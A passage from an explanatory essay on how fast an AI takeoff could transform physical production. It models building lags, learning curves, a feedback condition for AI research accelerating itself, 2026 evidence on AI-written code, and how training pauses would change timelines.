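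k × (1/g₀ − 1/g₁ + τ·ln(g₁/g₀))

years, where g₀ and g₁ are the growth rates at the beginning and end, and τ is the lag. The next table starts from Binder's 0.79 a year before lags.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Hundredfold expansion, no lag | With a half-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 5.8 years | 7.8 years |
| 5 | 3.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 | 3.0 years | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

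Learning at the average rate for the whole economy would save about three years. It would save little at the start, when production has hardly grown, so it can't remove the initial delay.

The savings could also be smaller than the table suggests. Most learning curves come from industries that grew over decades, during which general science and better computers also lowered costs. A robot industry that doubled every year would get as much practice in seven years as another industry got in forty, but it would have less time to test what it had learned. AI researchers might make up for that by finding improvements faster than people did.

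### What greater intelligence can and can't hurry

Superhuman AI would be best at shortening delays that come from planning. It could finish a factory's drawings in hours, check them against every supplier's catalogue, and order parts to arrive on the day the crew needed them. An AI system that had learned to install chipmaking equipment in Taiwan could also direct workers in Arizona from the first day, avoiding the shortage of skilled people that delayed TSMC's fab there.

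Other delays come from materials and machinery, as in chip fabs. Concrete has to cure, test wafers have to pass through the fab, and commissioning crews have to run new equipment long enough for its faults to appear. Builders can avoid some of the wait for concrete by using precast parts.

AI could speed up only part of the permitting process. It could write an environmental study in an afternoon, but officials would still have to read it and neighbours would have a right to object.

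Suppose a factory takes 24 months to build: six for planning and ordering, twelve for assembly, and six for curing, commissioning and tests. If AI makes planning and ordering ten times faster, robots working around the clock make assembly three times faster, and nothing shortens the last six months, the factory takes 10.6 months. Even if planning, ordering and assembly were instant, it would still take six months.

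The effective building lag falls by more than half, from a year to a little over five months, but the growth rate rises only from 0.49 to about 0.61 a year. That shortens a hundredfold expansion by a fifth, from 9.5 years to 7.6. For the one-year takeoff, still with its three-year initial delay, to have as short a transition as the ten-year takeoff, capital would have to grow at about 2.7 a year, doubling every three months. Better planning alone couldn't achieve that with today's machines.

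Slow experiments would delay the invention of new reactors or materials more than the copying of existing factories. Chan and colleagues warn that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation all take time. But copying a steelworks that already runs needs few experiments, and Binder's estimate of yearly doubling assumes no inventions. Slow experiments would matter more to the later acceleration that Davidson and Hadshar expect.

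### What the evidence from 2026 favours

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models produced those ratings. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

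None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. A hundredfold rise from a tiny share may still be a small share, and a count of code is higher when programs are longer, even if they do no more. Technical workers surveyed by the testing organisation METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with one model. People often misjudge their own productivity, so the upward trend is more informative than the numbers themselves.

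Cunningham and colleagues provide a better test, because they ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

They estimate that the return to research is about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third quantity, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on that score, is about 6.5, so a 10% efficiency gain adds about 0.6 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 is about 0.15). They estimate that each point now makes it around 9% more productive. Multiplying the three quantities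 gives about 0.6, below the threshold of 1, so AI is speeding up research but progress still depends on more people and chips.

The authors call this a rough calculation, and each input could be wrong by enough to change the answer. They also think the 9% is rising. Chan and colleagues say that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they rely on the same calculation, so their view is not independent evidence. The group includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Samuel Hammond, who doubts that growth of 30% a year could last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead derives the conditions for a software explosion from how quickly AI is automating research, which outsiders can already partly observe.

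Passing the threshold would not necessarily transform the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most work requires. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer at once, so it might become very good at optimising code while remaining poor at running a building site. Rapid progress could also stall within AI research. For example, if two processes each use half the compute and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles.

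Robotics is much further behind, since today's humanoids are few and can do little useful work. The evidence favours a fast takeoff in software and a slower one in physical work. A transition to AI-dominated production would then begin only when robots caught up, and by then companies would have built many more chips and power stations. That resembles the five-year takeoff more than the one-year one.

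Few firms would buy millions of robots that couldn't yet do the job, so there would still be few robots at the end of the wait. The forecast would also be wrong if robots lacked only better software. An AI system that learned to control existing hardware well could close the gap within months, and the shortage of robot bodies would then be most severe.

### What a pause would change

Davidson's estimates don't account for an unusually large effort to slow AI development, such as delaying new systems by more than six months. Forethought lists several ways to slow down, including monthly limits on how much AI may improve and required pauses when it reaches certain abilities.

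The effect of a voluntary pause in training would depend on whether construction stopped too. Suppose every leading company stopped training for a year before capable AI arrived. If they kept building data centres and power stations, and capital kept growing 25% a year, the transition would be about five months shorter and would end seven months later. If investors lost confidence and stopped building as well, the transition would be just as long and would end a year later. A pause of a few weeks would make little difference in either case.

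A pause after capable AI arrived would count as part of the transition. A one-year ban on automated construction would lengthen the transition by about seven months if human crews kept capital growing at 25% a year, and by a year if they stopped building too.

A pause by one company would have much less effect, since its rivals could continue. Even a pause by all the companies might lose some of its effect after it ended. If the compute available for training kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the first training run after a year's pause could be 4.5 times larger than the last one before it. Takeoff would then start later but go faster, unless the companies also agreed to limit the size of training runs.
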